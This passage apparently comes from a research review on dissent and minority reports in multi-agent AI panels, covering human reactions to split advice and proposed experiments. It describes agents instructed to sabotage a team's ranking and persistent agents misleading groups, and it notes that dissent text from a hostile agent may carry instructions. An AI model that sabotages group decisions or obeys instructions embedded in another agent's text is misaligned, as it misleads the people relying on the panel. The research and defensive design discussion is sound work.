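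When one advisor dissented, participants were much more likely to keep their own correct answers, but they also rejected more good advice. The two effects roughly cancelled out. In these cases of disagreement, their final answers were right 47% to 51% of the time after split advice and 53% to 57% after unanimous advice. Across all cases where a panel of three split, participants were still more accurate after reading the advice than before. When five advisors split three to two, the advice did not significantly improve accuracy, and confidence fell in two of the three tasks.

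The study does not isolate the effect of showing dissent, because the cases that split the panels were probably harder than those on which they agreed, and no group saw the majority's advice with the dissent hidden. The dissent was also presented as one more piece of advice in a list, with no comparison of the two sides or suggestion of what would settle the disagreement.

Written arguments may affect readers differently from a tally. Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which people secretly posed as an AI system and gave users arguments for competing options. The users then reviewed more of the contentious cases themselves. That is a desirable response to a minority report, but it does not show that their decisions improved.

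Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, also studied human reactions to groups of agents. Their 127 participants faced agents that all opposed them, a single dissenting agent, or dissent that gradually spread. Lee and Lee warn that both agreement and dissent among agents can distort human judgement. A vivid minority report could therefore lead readers to overrate a weak objection.

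An AI model that receives a dissent from other agents may give it too little weight. In an experiment in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a moderator agent heard a majority of non-technical analysts back the wrong plan and a minority of software engineers back the right one. In two versions of the experiment, the moderator started out against the majority's plan, but 72.5% and 50% of its outputs still sided with the majority.

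A direct test would use the same questions and split votes for all readers. One group would see only the majority's answer, a second would also see the vote count, and a third would see the full report. Dissenters would have to be wrong roughly as often as they are in practice, because any report would look helpful if the minority were usually right. The researchers would also need to measure reading time, since a council that receives a report with every recommendation may soon stop reading the reports.

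### Protecting a minority that is wrong

Any rule that protects minority views also protects mistaken and dishonest ones. A few persistent agents can mislead the rest of a group, as both *Believed but Not Said* and *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026) found.

Pressure toward consensus can offer some protection against sabotage. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) describes teams whose results hardly suffered when one member was instructed to sabotage the group's ranking of survival equipment. The paper suggests that averaging members' views, which stops teams from making full use of an expert, may also weaken a saboteur's influence. A protocol that shields dissenters from pressure to agree might therefore make better use of experts but also be more vulnerable to saboteurs.

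Recording a dissent protects it less than giving it extra influence would. A designer can let the majority's answer stand and add the minority's reasons only after the vote, so that a hostile agent gains no additional votes or speaking turns. However, someone or something may still read and act on that agent's dissent. If the reader is another AI agent, the program should treat the dissent as unverified text and not carry out any instructions in it. A human reader should be able to see how many of the same panel's earlier dissents proved right and how many proved wrong.
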